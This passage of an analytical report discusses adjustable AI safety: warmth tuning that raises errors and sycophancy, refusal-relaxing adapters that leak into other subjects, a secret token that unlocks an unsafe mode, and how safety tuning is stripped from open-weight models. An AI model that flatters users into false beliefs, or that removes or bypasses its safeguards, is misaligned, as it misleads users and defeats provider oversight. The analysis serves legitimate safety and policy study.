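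### Do people prefer sliders to prompts?

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, compared the two in a study of 16 people with experience writing prompts. Their interface produces 30 drafts for the user's prompt and records the activations for each. It then finds the directions in which the drafts differ most and makes sliders from as many as three of them. A second model names each slider by comparing drafts from its two ends. For an urgent message to colleagues, the sliders were Urgency, Formality and Directness. Each ran from −1.5 to +1.5, with the unsteered draft in the middle.

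Participants revised drafts for the same five tasks in two ways, with the sliders and by typing instructions. Both versions used Qwen3.5-4B, and half the participants started with each.

| Measure | Prompting | Sliders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median, 1 to 7) | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration (median, 1 to 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success (median, 1 to 7) | 6 | 6 |
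| Average minutes per task | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Participants who felt more in control | 7 | 9 |
| Participants who would choose it for their own writing | 8 | 8 |

The sliders made the work feel easier. They also suggested changes that people wanted but had not thought of. Of the 16 participants, 15 disagreed that they would have asked for the same changes in a prompt. One participant, revising a description of a storm, could not find a word for the effect they wanted until they saw a slider called Dissonance. But people would not necessarily choose the easier tool, and several asked for sliders and prompts together. The full interface allows both, but Mallavarapu and Gu told participants to rely on the sliders in the slider half of the study, which probably made the sliders feel more restrictive.

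When asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, participants gave a median rating of 4.5 on a scale where 4 is neutral. The difference from neutral was not statistically significant. Thirteen people used a view that highlighted every change to the draft. That view is a good safeguard for someone editing a message they already understand. It would be much less useful to someone asking a medical question, who could see that the wording had changed but not whether the new answer was wrong.

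The sample was small, most participants were under 25, and nobody independently rated the finished texts. Participants could presumably tell which interface was the researchers' new one. The study supports sliders as a convenience for drafting, but it did not measure factual accuracy.

### Can a warmer tone make a model less reliable?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of training for warmth on five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same meaning and facts. They trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with the original on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

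The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, after adjusting for differences between models and tasks, was 7.43 points. The abstract gives a much larger range of 10 to 30 points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35%, so an increase of 7 points is substantial.

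What the user said about themselves mattered too:

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.24 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any further training would have done this damage by training three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. Shorter replies did not explain the result either, since the gap was still 6.99 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

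Ordinary checks would have missed most of this. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics barely moved, except that the smallest model dropped 8.6 points in general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A provider could therefore truthfully say that a warmer model has the same capabilities and follows the same safety rules, even though it more often tells a sad user that a false belief is correct.

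None of these experiments tested a setting in a product. The closest one used a system prompt to ask three of the original models for warmth. Accuracy fell in some cases, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B when users stated false beliefs, but the effects were generally smaller and less consistent than those of training. If ChatGPT's warmth setting is an instruction in the prompt, this result is more relevant than the training results, but it doesn't show whether the setting affects accuracy.

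Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also used system prompts, on the more recent GPT-5.4-mini, to change how readily the model agreed with people. An "objective" version put accuracy first, a "soft" version was supportive and disagreed only gently, and a "hard" version put agreement ahead of accuracy. A simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers and argued for different ones.

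| GPT-5.4-mini (%) | Objective | No added prompt | Soft | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge, MMLU-Pro | 53.0 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Correct after pressure, TruthfulQA | 81.9 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 8.7 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 20.3 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 71.6 |

The instructions that produced the fall to 8.7% told the model to put agreement first, and no sensible provider would label them "warmer". The soft version is a fairer comparison. It lost 15 points under pressure, while its general knowledge score stayed within a point of the ordinary model's. But its prompt asked for agreement as well as kindness, and Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the effects of the two.

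The effect also varies between models. In role-playing tests, *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that agreeable characters generally made models more likely to validate users' opinions. The strength of this relationship differed widely, however, and some models showed no relationship or the reverse. Tone prompts, like steering vectors, therefore need retesting whenever the model changes.

### Choice and its hidden costs

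OpenAI has a good argument for letting users choose a tone. When the company expanded ChatGPT's personalities in late 2025, Fidji Simo wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that ChatGPT had more than 800 million users, some of whom wanted blunt answers and others empathy. People can also ask for warmth in an ordinary message, so removing the setting would not remove the risk.

A saved setting adds somewhat to that risk because it stays on after the user has forgotten it. Someone might choose "More" warmth for company in the evening and months later ask about a drug dose. Simo gives health as an example of a subject that calls for more empathy, but Ibrahim and colleagues measured the largest rise in errors on medical questions. Simo also worries about personalisation that only tells people what they want to hear.

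User ratings are a poor way to tell whether that has happened. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of their four versions. The objective version scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard version. It scored 3.73 for trust, against 4.26 for the model with no added prompt. The study measured manner and accuracy in different tasks, so people may have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its accuracy. Still, a company that chose its default by satisfaction alone would have rejected the version that best resisted pressure to change its answers.

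In the same data, neither flattering version received significantly better ratings than the ordinary model, so a provider may lose little approval by keeping a warmth setting modest. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

I think providers should offer warmth as a choice, but only after testing each position for accuracy. The test should use open answers, and some of the questions should include a false belief, an expression of sadness or repeated pushback. It also has to be large enough. If the default setting gets 12% of answers wrong, a tester needs roughly 370 questions at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 7.4 points, and about 2,000 to detect a rise of 3. (These figures treat the settings as independent samples. Asking the same questions at each setting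 should reduce the number.)

If the "More" setting turns out to be less accurate, a warning in the menu is the weakest remedy, since few people will remember it when they ask a question. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* recommends instructing the model to be supportive but put accuracy first, and the provider would then have to repeat the test. The model could also write its answer in the default tone and then rewrite it more warmly. Ibrahim and colleagues made their training data in much the same way, and checked a sample of 50 rewrites against the originals. Rewriting would take extra computation and nobody has shown that it works in a product, but it would give the provider two versions of the same answer to compare.

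## Setting limits on who may weaken the safety tuning

A provider can offer a warmer tone to everyone, but weaker refusals are harder to offer because a toxicologist may need answers that the provider would not want to give a stranger. A provider that hosts its model can check who is asking before it weakens any refusals.

### Written rules from approved customers

Controllable Safety Alignment (Zhang et al., ICLR 2025) lets a customer's safety experts write the model's safety rules in ordinary language. The provider reviews the rules, edits them if necessary and adds them to the system prompt. The customer's other staff use the model under those rules and can't write their own.

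Models follow such rules poorly without special training. Zhang and colleagues collected about 40,000 prompts, some harmless and some risky, and defined eight categories of risk, such as violence and privacy violations. A set of rules could allow any combination of the eight categories. The researchers worded each of the 256 possible combinations in ten ways, producing 2,560 sets of rules. They paired each prompt with four of these sets, some that allowed the content and some that did not. GPT-4o and a copy of it that they had trained to refuse much less then wrote several answers for each pair.

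The researchers gave each answer 0.1 penalty points for each category of risk it contained that the rules allowed, 3 for each category they forbade, and 1 for not addressing the request. Suppose the prompt asks for a fight scene. If the rules allow violence, the scene gets 0.1 and a refusal gets 1, so the scene is the better answer. If the rules forbid violence, the scene gets 3, so the refusal is better. The researchers turned these scores into 122,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and never used an answer with forbidden content as the better one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B first to imitate the better answers and then to prefer them to the worse ones.

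To test the result, they used this score:

score = average of (h × f)

Here h is how helpful a reply is, from 0 to 1, and f is 1 if the reply follows the rules and −1 if it breaks them. A refusal has an h of 0, so a model that refused everything would score 0. So would a model whose replies were all equally helpful but broke the rules half the time. The score also doesn't reflect how serious each violation is, so a provider needs to look at the violations separately.

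| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Score | Helpful and within the rules | Helpful but against the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and five examples in the prompt | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| After the special training | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Unfamiliar risks, rules and examples only | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Unfamiliar risks, after the special training | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |

The unfamiliar risks were weapons, drugs and sexual content, which the researchers had left out of training. In both halves of the table, the training roughly doubled the score and nearly tripled the violations. Having the model check its own replies afterwards cut violations on familiar risks from 5.2% to 3.0%, but also cut helpful replies within the rules to 45.5%. General ability fell by only about one point.

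A person then rated the model's replies to 200 more realistic prompts. The model scored 0.597, and 77% of its replies were helpful and followed the rules, while 8% were helpful but broke them. Violations were more common on requests that the rules restricted. The model broke the rules in about 16% of replies to requests they forbade entirely and in 8 of 21 replies to requests they partly allowed.

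Putting this skill into a detachable component seems difficult. When Zhang and colleagues trained a LoRA, the score on familiar risks was 0.280, compared with 0.408 when they trained all the weights. Later work develops the written rules in other ways. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a reward model that scores answers against those rules during training, and *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) assigns a separate response to each category of risk.

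### Relaxing one subject at a time

*PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate adapter for each sensitive subject instead of relying on the model to interpret written rules. Each adapter weakens the starting model's refusals of harmful requests on one subject only. It is trained to shift the model's activations away from refusal on that subject and to leave them unchanged on everything else. The provider keeps the adapters on its own servers and loads the ones that match a customer's verified credentials. If a customer is approved for two subjects, the provider adds the two adapters together.

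This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a safety adapter that fails to load leaves everyone with a model that refuses too little. If one of these adapters fails to load, a customer gets a model that refuses too much, which is a safer failure.

The researchers measured how far each approval spread, using questions about hazardous chemistry, biology and cybersecurity and a separate set of generally harmful requests:

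| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, approved subject | Chemistry refused | Biology refused | Cybersecurity refused | General harm refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

Approving chemistry led the model to answer 25% of biology questions, up from about 7%. Approving cybersecurity led it to answer 15% of generally harmful requests, up from under 1%, and no security credential would justify answering those. An earlier method, which steers activations only when a prompt seems to match the approved subject, weakened refusals in other subjects even more. When it allowed chemistry, the refusal rate for biology questions fell to 46.1%.

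Across the three subjects, the model answered about 10% of the questions it had no approval for. It answered about 7% of those questions correctly, so most of the leaked answers were probably right.

Approving one subject also weakens refusals on other subjects, especially related ones. In Llama 2, approving violent content lowered refusals of requests about illegal activity from 100% to 76%. Tan and colleagues reduce this problem by training on the unapproved prompts that an adapter is most likely to let through. In Llama 3.1, approving hate speech cut refusals of disinformation requests from 99% to 63% without this training, but only to 86% with it.

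Even with the adapters, the four models still refused between 7% and 18% of requests on the approved subject, across five kinds of general harm. These figures come from a search for typical refusal phrases, and the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, so the models could answer more requests they should refuse when the prompts are new. The method can also add refusals. For an Arab publisher whose rules forbid pork and alcohol, it raised Llama 2's correct refusals from 34.5% to 86.2%.

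### Matching the setting to a person

*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes an image generator whose strictness depends on a profile of the user. The researchers invented 1,000 users, each with an age, gender, religion and state of health, and had a language model decide which kinds of image each should not see. They then trained extra layers that use the profile while the model generates an image. For testing, they chose five typical users to represent five levels of strictness.

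With the image model SDXL, an automatic measure of inappropriate content fell from 0.31 without the extra layers to 0.18 at the mildest level and 0.05 at the strictest. Image quality hardly changed at the mildest level but was clearly worse at the strictest, where the usual error measure rose from 22.0 to 34.1. The levels offer a useful range of control, but the results for matching individual users' preferences were much weaker. An AI judge checked whether each image avoided what the user wanted blocked and kept what the user accepted. For users who were not in the training data, 64.3% of images passed, compared with 56.7% from the unmodified model.

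The profiles are also a questionable basis for a setting. Lei and colleagues' instructions to the language model suggest blocking hateful images and propaganda for Muslim, Christian and Buddhist users, and shocking images for users in poor physical health. Real people with the same religion or illness disagree about what should be blocked, and the provider would have to hold sensitive data to guess their preferences when it could ask them instead.

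### A secret switch

*Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study at the AI conference AAAI, describes one model with three modes. The safe mode gives lawful, constructive answers, the refusing mode turns down risky requests, and the unsafe mode answers without restrictions so that the company's own testers can look for weaknesses. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write an answer of each kind to thousands of prompts, and labelled each kind with its own random string of characters, called a "magic token". The trained model answers in whichever mode the token in its system prompt selects. The provider's server adds the token, and users never see it.

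| Mode selected | Safe, constructive replies | Refusals | Unsafe replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 95.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 88.6% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe | 31.8% | 0.4% | 67.8% |

Some test prompts were harmless, which explains many of the safe replies in the last row.

Members of the public need only the token to open the unsafe mode, so the provider has to keep it secret. Guessing is not the main danger, because the published examples have eight characters, which allows about 2.8 trillion combinations of lower-case letters and digits. When Si and colleagues tried random tokens on a version of the model trained for English and Chinese, its English safety score fell from 97.5 to 90.8 out of 100. That is still well above the original Qwen3-8B's 78.3, so a wrong token reduces safety somewhat but does not open the unsafe mode.

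A leak is more worrying, because an employee, a server log or a trick that makes the model repeat its system prompt could reveal the token. The study does not test whether the real token works when a user types it into an ordinary message. A company can change a leaked password in minutes, but the model learned this token in training, so replacing it probably means retraining the model. Anyone who stole the weights would also have the unsafe mode.

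Zhang and colleagues also put their written rules in the prompt, and they acknowledge that a user's message might try to override the rules. But reading the rules doesn't unlock anything. A strength setting, α, is safer still in this respect because it is set in the provider's software, where nothing a user types should change it. A provider that wants an unsafe mode for testing could keep it in a separate copy of the model that the public service can't reach. Using a separate copy gives up the saving that led Si and colleagues to combine the modes. They leave misuse of the unsafe mode to future work.

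### Limits by age

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically gives this version to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. Extra protections apply by default to areas such as self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content.

OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* explains who can change the "Reduce sensitive content" setting. Adults can turn it on or off, but teenagers can't turn it off. A parent with a linked account may be able to turn it off for them, though the other teen protections stay on. A school or employer can set it for everyone in its workspace. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent receives a notice.

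These limits depend on estimating age correctly, and OpenAI's launch announcement gives no error rate for its estimates. If the software classifies a 15-year-old in the teen version as an adult, it turns the switch off and ends the parent's control, though it notifies them both. An adult mistaken for a teenager can verify their age to have the protections removed, but many teenagers mistaken for adults have no reason to report the error.

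A provider can also use age to justify weaker limits. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive planned to let verified adults generate erotica. By March 2026 the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributed the decision to internal and investor opposition, while TechSpot reported that OpenAI wanted to focus on other products.

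### Combining the limits

| Limit | What it restricts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded range | How far anyone can move the strength | The same number can mean different behaviour after retraining |
| Fixed minimum | What any setting can unlock | The provider's choice binds people who disagree with it |
| Approval by role or age | Who gets a weaker setting | False credentials, shared accounts and wrong age estimates |
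| Relaxation by subject | Which refusals weaken | Leaks into related subjects |
| Logging | How long misuse goes unnoticed | It acts after the event and may store private conversations |

The lowest permitted α may protect less well after the provider retrains the adapter, so limiting α to a range doesn't guarantee a minimum level of protection. That minimum has to come from something the setting can't change, such as the starting model or a filter like Gemini's child-safety blocks. Goodfire instead left harmful features off its menu of adjustable features.

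The provider's login system should establish a user's role, since anyone can type "I am a doctor". Tan and colleagues assume that this check has already happened, and call it a "challenging and open question". Even when the role is certain, the model may not limit its answers to what that role allows. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury et al., 2025) tested whether models that write database queries would serve only authorised roles. A second step that checked each query against the access policy reduced how often requests were wrongly allowed.

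A useful log records who approved a relaxation, which account used it, and the setting and version of the component. If a later test uncovers a leak, the provider can then find the customers it affects. Keeping the conversations themselves is harder to justify. OpenAI's parental notices are a possible compromise, since trained reviewers check serious self-harm concerns and the parent receives a brief description without the transcript. (During a suspicious session, the provider can also raise an adapter's strength.)

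### A hospital, a novelist and a 15-year-old

Suppose a hospital pharmacist, a novelist and a 15-year-old all ask the same hosted model what an overdose of a common painkiller does to the body.

| | Pharmacist | Novelist | 15-year-old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the provider knows | The hospital's login confirms the role | The user is probably an adult | The user is probably under 18 |
| Setting | Refusals relaxed for medicines only | Ordinary adult setting, with more violence allowed in fiction | Full strength plus teen protections, with no control over either |
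| Answer | Toxic doses, symptoms over time and treatment | What the character feels and what a witness would notice, without doses | The danger, how to get urgent help if someone has taken too much, and an offer of support |
| Log | Account, approver, setting and version | Setting and version | Setting and version, with serious concerns going to a trained reviewer |

If any of them asks for help with a chemical weapon, the model refuses.

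The pharmacist has the most freedom and passes the strictest check. Palette's leaks suggest that the provider should test the hospital's version on nearby subjects, such as poisons and illegal drugs, before switching it on.

Novelists have no licence to show, and anyone can claim to be writing a book, so the provider should relax the safety tuning for fiction only as far as it would for any adult. Some 15-year-olds whom the software mistakes for adults will also get this setting. That is a good reason to leave doses out of answers to novelists, even though honest novelists lose some detail.

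### Whose values the minimum enforces

A fixed minimum lets one company impose its values on everyone who uses its model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that social norms conflict and that someone has to decide whose values come first, and their review process leaves that decision to the provider. A list of universal harms can also include content that not everyone considers harmful. Lei and colleagues excluded three kinds of image from the personal settings because they considered all three universally unsafe. One was political content, which would include an ordinary campaign poster.

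Adjustable safety does not answer the objection if someone other than the user controls the setting. Si and colleagues trained a version of their model with separate tokens for American and Chinese policies, and took the Chinese categories from an official regulation. Whoever controls such a switch can use it to follow local norms, but also to enforce local censorship.

The best argument for limits is that some harms fall on people who never chose the setting. A user who turns off a block on gory images accepts what they will see, but a woman whose face appears in a fake nude or the target of a harassment campaign never agreed to the harm. Lei and colleagues overlook this difference in their profiles, which treat harassment, like gore, as something a user may or may not mind seeing.

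This reply justifies a narrower minimum than a cautious company might want. That minimum covers help with weapons, fraud or stalking, and sexual images of children or of real people who have not agreed to them, but not swearing, gore or erotic fiction for adults. Self-harm is harder to place because the user bears most of the harm but may not be choosing freely in a crisis. A setting they chose months earlier is also weak evidence of what they want now. A provider could let adults discuss the subject frankly while keeping crisis support on at every setting.

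A government could also stretch "harm to others" to cover blasphemy or criticism of its leaders. A provider can guard against this by naming specific acts in its minimum, publishing the list and hearing appeals. Users who still object can switch providers, although that helps less if the large providers all adopt the same list. For the gravest harms, the provider should accept some mistaken refusals, because a user who is wrongly refused can often find the answer elsewhere, while a third party may not recover from the harm an answer causes. Swearing and gore don't put third parties at such risk, so the adult using the model should decide whether to allow them.

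## Estimating what easier removal adds to open-release risk

A provider can enforce a fixed minimum of safety tuning only on a hosted model. Users of an open-weight model can leave out a separate safety file, but they can also remove safety tuning that is merged into the weights by retraining the model. The separate file therefore adds risk only if it makes removal easier, more common or more harmful. Nobody seems to have measured that difference directly, but a 2026 survey of altered models provides some indirect evidence.

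### The case for a small effect

Safety tuning gives weak protection even when it is merged into the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises several studies in which researchers removed the safety tuning of open models for a few hundred dollars or less. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that enough retraining on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model.

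Developers also often publish the starting model alongside the tuned one. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) lists dozens of such pairs, from families including DeepSeek, Falcon, Granite and Llama 2. *Chat Vector* (2023) describes subtracting Llama 2 from its chat version, then adding the difference to a copy of Llama 2 that had received further training in another language. The copy could then follow instructions in that language and had gained some of the chat model's harmlessness. *Inference time LLM alignment in single and multidomain preference spectrum* (2024) obtains an "alignment vector" by the same subtraction. A published pair therefore already gives users a kind of detachable component, which they can apply at any strength, including a negative one.

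Finally, only one person has to do the work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort the people who might misuse an open model into four groups. Ordinary users run whatever they can download. Skilled developers have a single machine and public retraining tools, professional teams can retrain a whole model, and the best-resourced groups have money and expertise comparable to the original developer's. A professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users can then run it without any special skill. (The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that releases open-weight models.)

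### The case for a larger effect

Casper and colleagues conclude from the weakness of safeguards that protection against tampering can at best make harmful retraining sufficiently onerous. If that effort is the only protection, a design that lets people skip it removes the protection.

Small obstacles seem to stop some people. The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. It also says that taking a harmful model down from a hosting site is a significant barrier to casual misusers, even though determined people can find another copy.

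The argument from published pairs also has a weakness. The published starting model has often only been pre-trained, so it makes a poor assistant. But a detachable safety component may be added to a model that already follows instructions, such as Zephyr-7B. Leaving out the component then gives the user a helpful assistant that rarely refuses.

Reversing the whole difference between a pre-trained model and its chat version is likely to damage other skills along with the refusals. A component that contains only safety tuning isolates the part that a misuser would want to reverse, and in some experiments, reversing safety tuning made models more harmful than removing it did. Publishing the component separately also gives misusers new information if the developer would otherwise have published only the tuned model.

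### Defining the added risk

*International AI Safety Report* (2025) records a broad consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning how far a release raises or lowers a risk relative to existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. That definition compares publishing a model with not publishing it. The dispute about detachability needs a narrower comparison, between two ways of publishing the same model:

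added risk = R(separate safety component) − R(merged safety tuning)

Here R is the expected harm from each kind of release. The added risk could be close to zero even if the model would be very dangerous to publish in either form.

The two comparisons are easy to confuse. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On questions about hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. That result helps show what publishing the model would add, but it has no bearing on how a developer should package the safety tuning.

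A hypothetical example shows what affects the added risk. Suppose 10,000 people want a new model without its refusals. If the safety tuning is merged into the model, 200 of them have the skill to remove it. If it is a separate file, 8,000 can leave it out, 40 times as many. Now suppose one of the skilled people publishes an altered copy after five days, and 7,500 people can find and run it. The separate file then adds only 500 people and a five-day head start. If an equally capable altered model was already available, even the head start adds little risk.

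A ready-made safety component can also reduce risk overall, because developers need less skill to add safety to a model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes an adapter for a family of models that developers can attach to retrained versions without further training. This helps because ordinary retraining can accidentally weaken refusals, as LickyArc's medical training did. The paper still advises developers to measure safety with and without the adapter before a high-risk release.

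Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for estimating marginal risk, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. They adapt easily to the narrower comparison:

| Step | Question about a detachable safety component |
| --- | --- |
| Specify the threat | Who would leave out or reverse the component, and what harm would they do? |
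| Analyse the existing risk | Can those people already get an equally capable altered model? |
| Analyse existing defences | What prevents the harm now, apart from the model's refusals? |
| Show the marginal risk | How many more people would succeed, how much sooner, and with how much better a model? |
| Analyse how hard it is to defend against | Could the existing defences cope with the increase? |
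| State the uncertainty | Which of these answers are guesses? |

Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies of misuse disagreed partly because they covered different steps and made different assumptions. Disagreements about easier removal arise in the same way. People who expect it to have a small effect focus on the existing risk, and they would have to show that altered copies arrive quickly, work well and reach nearly everyone who wants one. Those who expect a larger effect focus on the effort that removal would no longer take, so they would have to show that this effort currently stops people who would otherwise do harm.

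### Counting altered models

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) provides evidence on both claims, although it surveys altered models in general rather than detachable components. The survey covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched a large model-sharing site with 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and reviewed everything published by 15 people or groups already known for altering models. An AI classifier sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% as false matches. The researchers then searched a code-sharing site for applications that use or recommend altered models.

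| What 10a Labs counted | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Original models with their refusals deliberately weakened | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies repackaged from altered models | 8,164 |
| Applications that use or recommend altered models | 1,643 |
| Applications classed as explicitly malicious | 411 (25%) |

There were about 2.4 repackaged copies for each original. Compression lets a model run on an ordinary computer, so the people who make these compressed copies are largely responsible for getting the models to ordinary users. Mostly different people weaken the refusals, and only 24% of those who altered models also repackaged them. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies.

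Most of this evidence suggests that the effect is small. Someone who wants a popular model without its refusals can probably download one. One account altered models from 72 families in 79 days, which suggests that an altered copy of a new model would appear soon after its release. 10a Labs also describes a company that commissioned an altered model and sells access to it online, so its customers need neither skill nor a powerful computer.

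However, the copies are very unevenly spread. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals have fewer than two each on average. A separate safety file could make more difference for a specialised or unpopular model, which may have no convenient altered copy.

The totals are also rough. The classifier made a single pass, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. Keyword searches miss models whose makers don't advertise the change. The survey counts listings, so it can count the same weights more than once, and it leaves out private copies and other sharing sites.

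### What happened when removal became automatic

Weakening a model's refusals took working knowledge of how the network operates until November 2025, when a new program reduced the job to a single command. People published about 338 new altered models a month over the next four and a half months, up from about 89 a month over the previous 22 months.

The number of people who had ever published an altered model also rose, from about 640 to at least 1,055. Newcomers averaged 29 a month before automation and about 92 a month afterwards. Of those who used the program, 49% stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75% of those who used retraining methods.

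This is probably the best evidence that effort holds people back, and a detachable component would reduce effort in much the same way. The program probably explains most of the first jump, though automation may not have caused the whole increase. In November the program produced 132 altered models, 55.5% of the month's total. Other methods produced about 106, not far above the earlier average of 89.

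The later months are harder to explain. In early 2026 the program's share was 54%. If that share held throughout the period, other methods were producing about 155 altered models a month, well above the old average. Perhaps the supply of new open models was growing, or more people had become interested. Some of the 155 may have come from the program, since 21% of the originals carried no sign of the method used. But some people who used the program would otherwise have used an older method, so not every model it produced was an extra one.

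A 22-month average also doesn't show any growth within those months. Because 10a Labs dated models by when they appeared online, its figures leave out any that were deleted before the researchers collected their data. This probably lowers the earlier figures more than the later ones. Without a comparison group, the survey can't separate these explanations.

Automation also reduces how much risk detachable safety tuning can add today. In 2024, a separate safety file would have saved a misuser some skilled work. Now, for any model that the program can handle, it would save them only from running a single command. As recently as November 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) stated that people with the technical skill to retrain a model could reverse certain safeguards. An estimate of added risk that assumes misusers need this skill may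 already be out of date.

Putting the safety tuning in a separate file could still let people remove refusals more completely. 10a Labs cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so removal often leaves some refusals behind. Whether leaving out the file would leave fewer depends on how much safety tuning the starting model already has.

### Applications followed convenience

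New applications followed a different pattern from new models, rising from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Their growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before removal became automatic, so automation can't have started the acceleration.

The acceleration coincided with improvements to a service that lets people install and run a model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention this service, while only 14% mention downloading a model directly from the model-sharing site. A single family of altered models powers 30% of the applications, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the service offering that family by default.

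This suggests that making an altered model easy to run may matter more than making it easy to produce. Both sides of the argument also tend to overlook the risk that someone who repackages a model with a detachable safety component could leave the component out by mistake, or because the software doesn't support it. Everyone who installed that copy would then get the model without its safety tuning, including people who never wanted it removed.

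The evidence about cause is weaker here than for automation, because many things were growing at the same time. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites nearly 150,000 public generative AI projects on the same code-sharing site in 2024, 98% more than in 2023. 10a Labs did not compare the applications in its survey with similar ones built on unaltered open models. If both kinds grew at the same rate, the rise may reflect general interest in AI more than demand for models without refusals.

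### What the survey cannot say about harm

10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious based on their apparent purpose, not on how people used them. These purposes were hacking, fraud, producing malware and making content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 75% ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The largest group was general chatbots, at 37%. Nine applications were dedicated malware generators.

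Popularity is also a poor guide to harm. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (public bookmarks on the code-sharing site), or about seven each, so most of them probably had few users. But one competent criminal could do more damage than thousands of curious people, and might not star the application. The survey did not count victims or examine whether the people behind the malicious applications could have done the same things with an ordinary model.

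It is also weak evidence about the most capable models. About 41% of the models in the survey had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on home computers. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. Removing the safety tuning is a small part of such a group's costs, so having the tuning in a separate file would save it little. The file could matter more to a small company that can afford to rent the computers but has nobody who knows how to retrain a model.

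Developers could fill some of these gaps by testing their models with the safeguards removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that makers of open-weight models were doing so comprehensively. Toh and Jain explain that such testing matters because a safety test of the released model gives little information about the altered versions people make from it. Tse and colleagues add that the difference in dangerous capabilities between models with and without safeguards grows with model size, so results from small models may understate the problem.

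Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. The warning is fair for more capable future models, but it doesn't show that detachability would make such misuse more likely, which needs its own evidence.

### What official reports have concluded

In 2024, when far fewer altered models existed, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on open-weight models, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, the risk from other technologies, and the risk from open models already available. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

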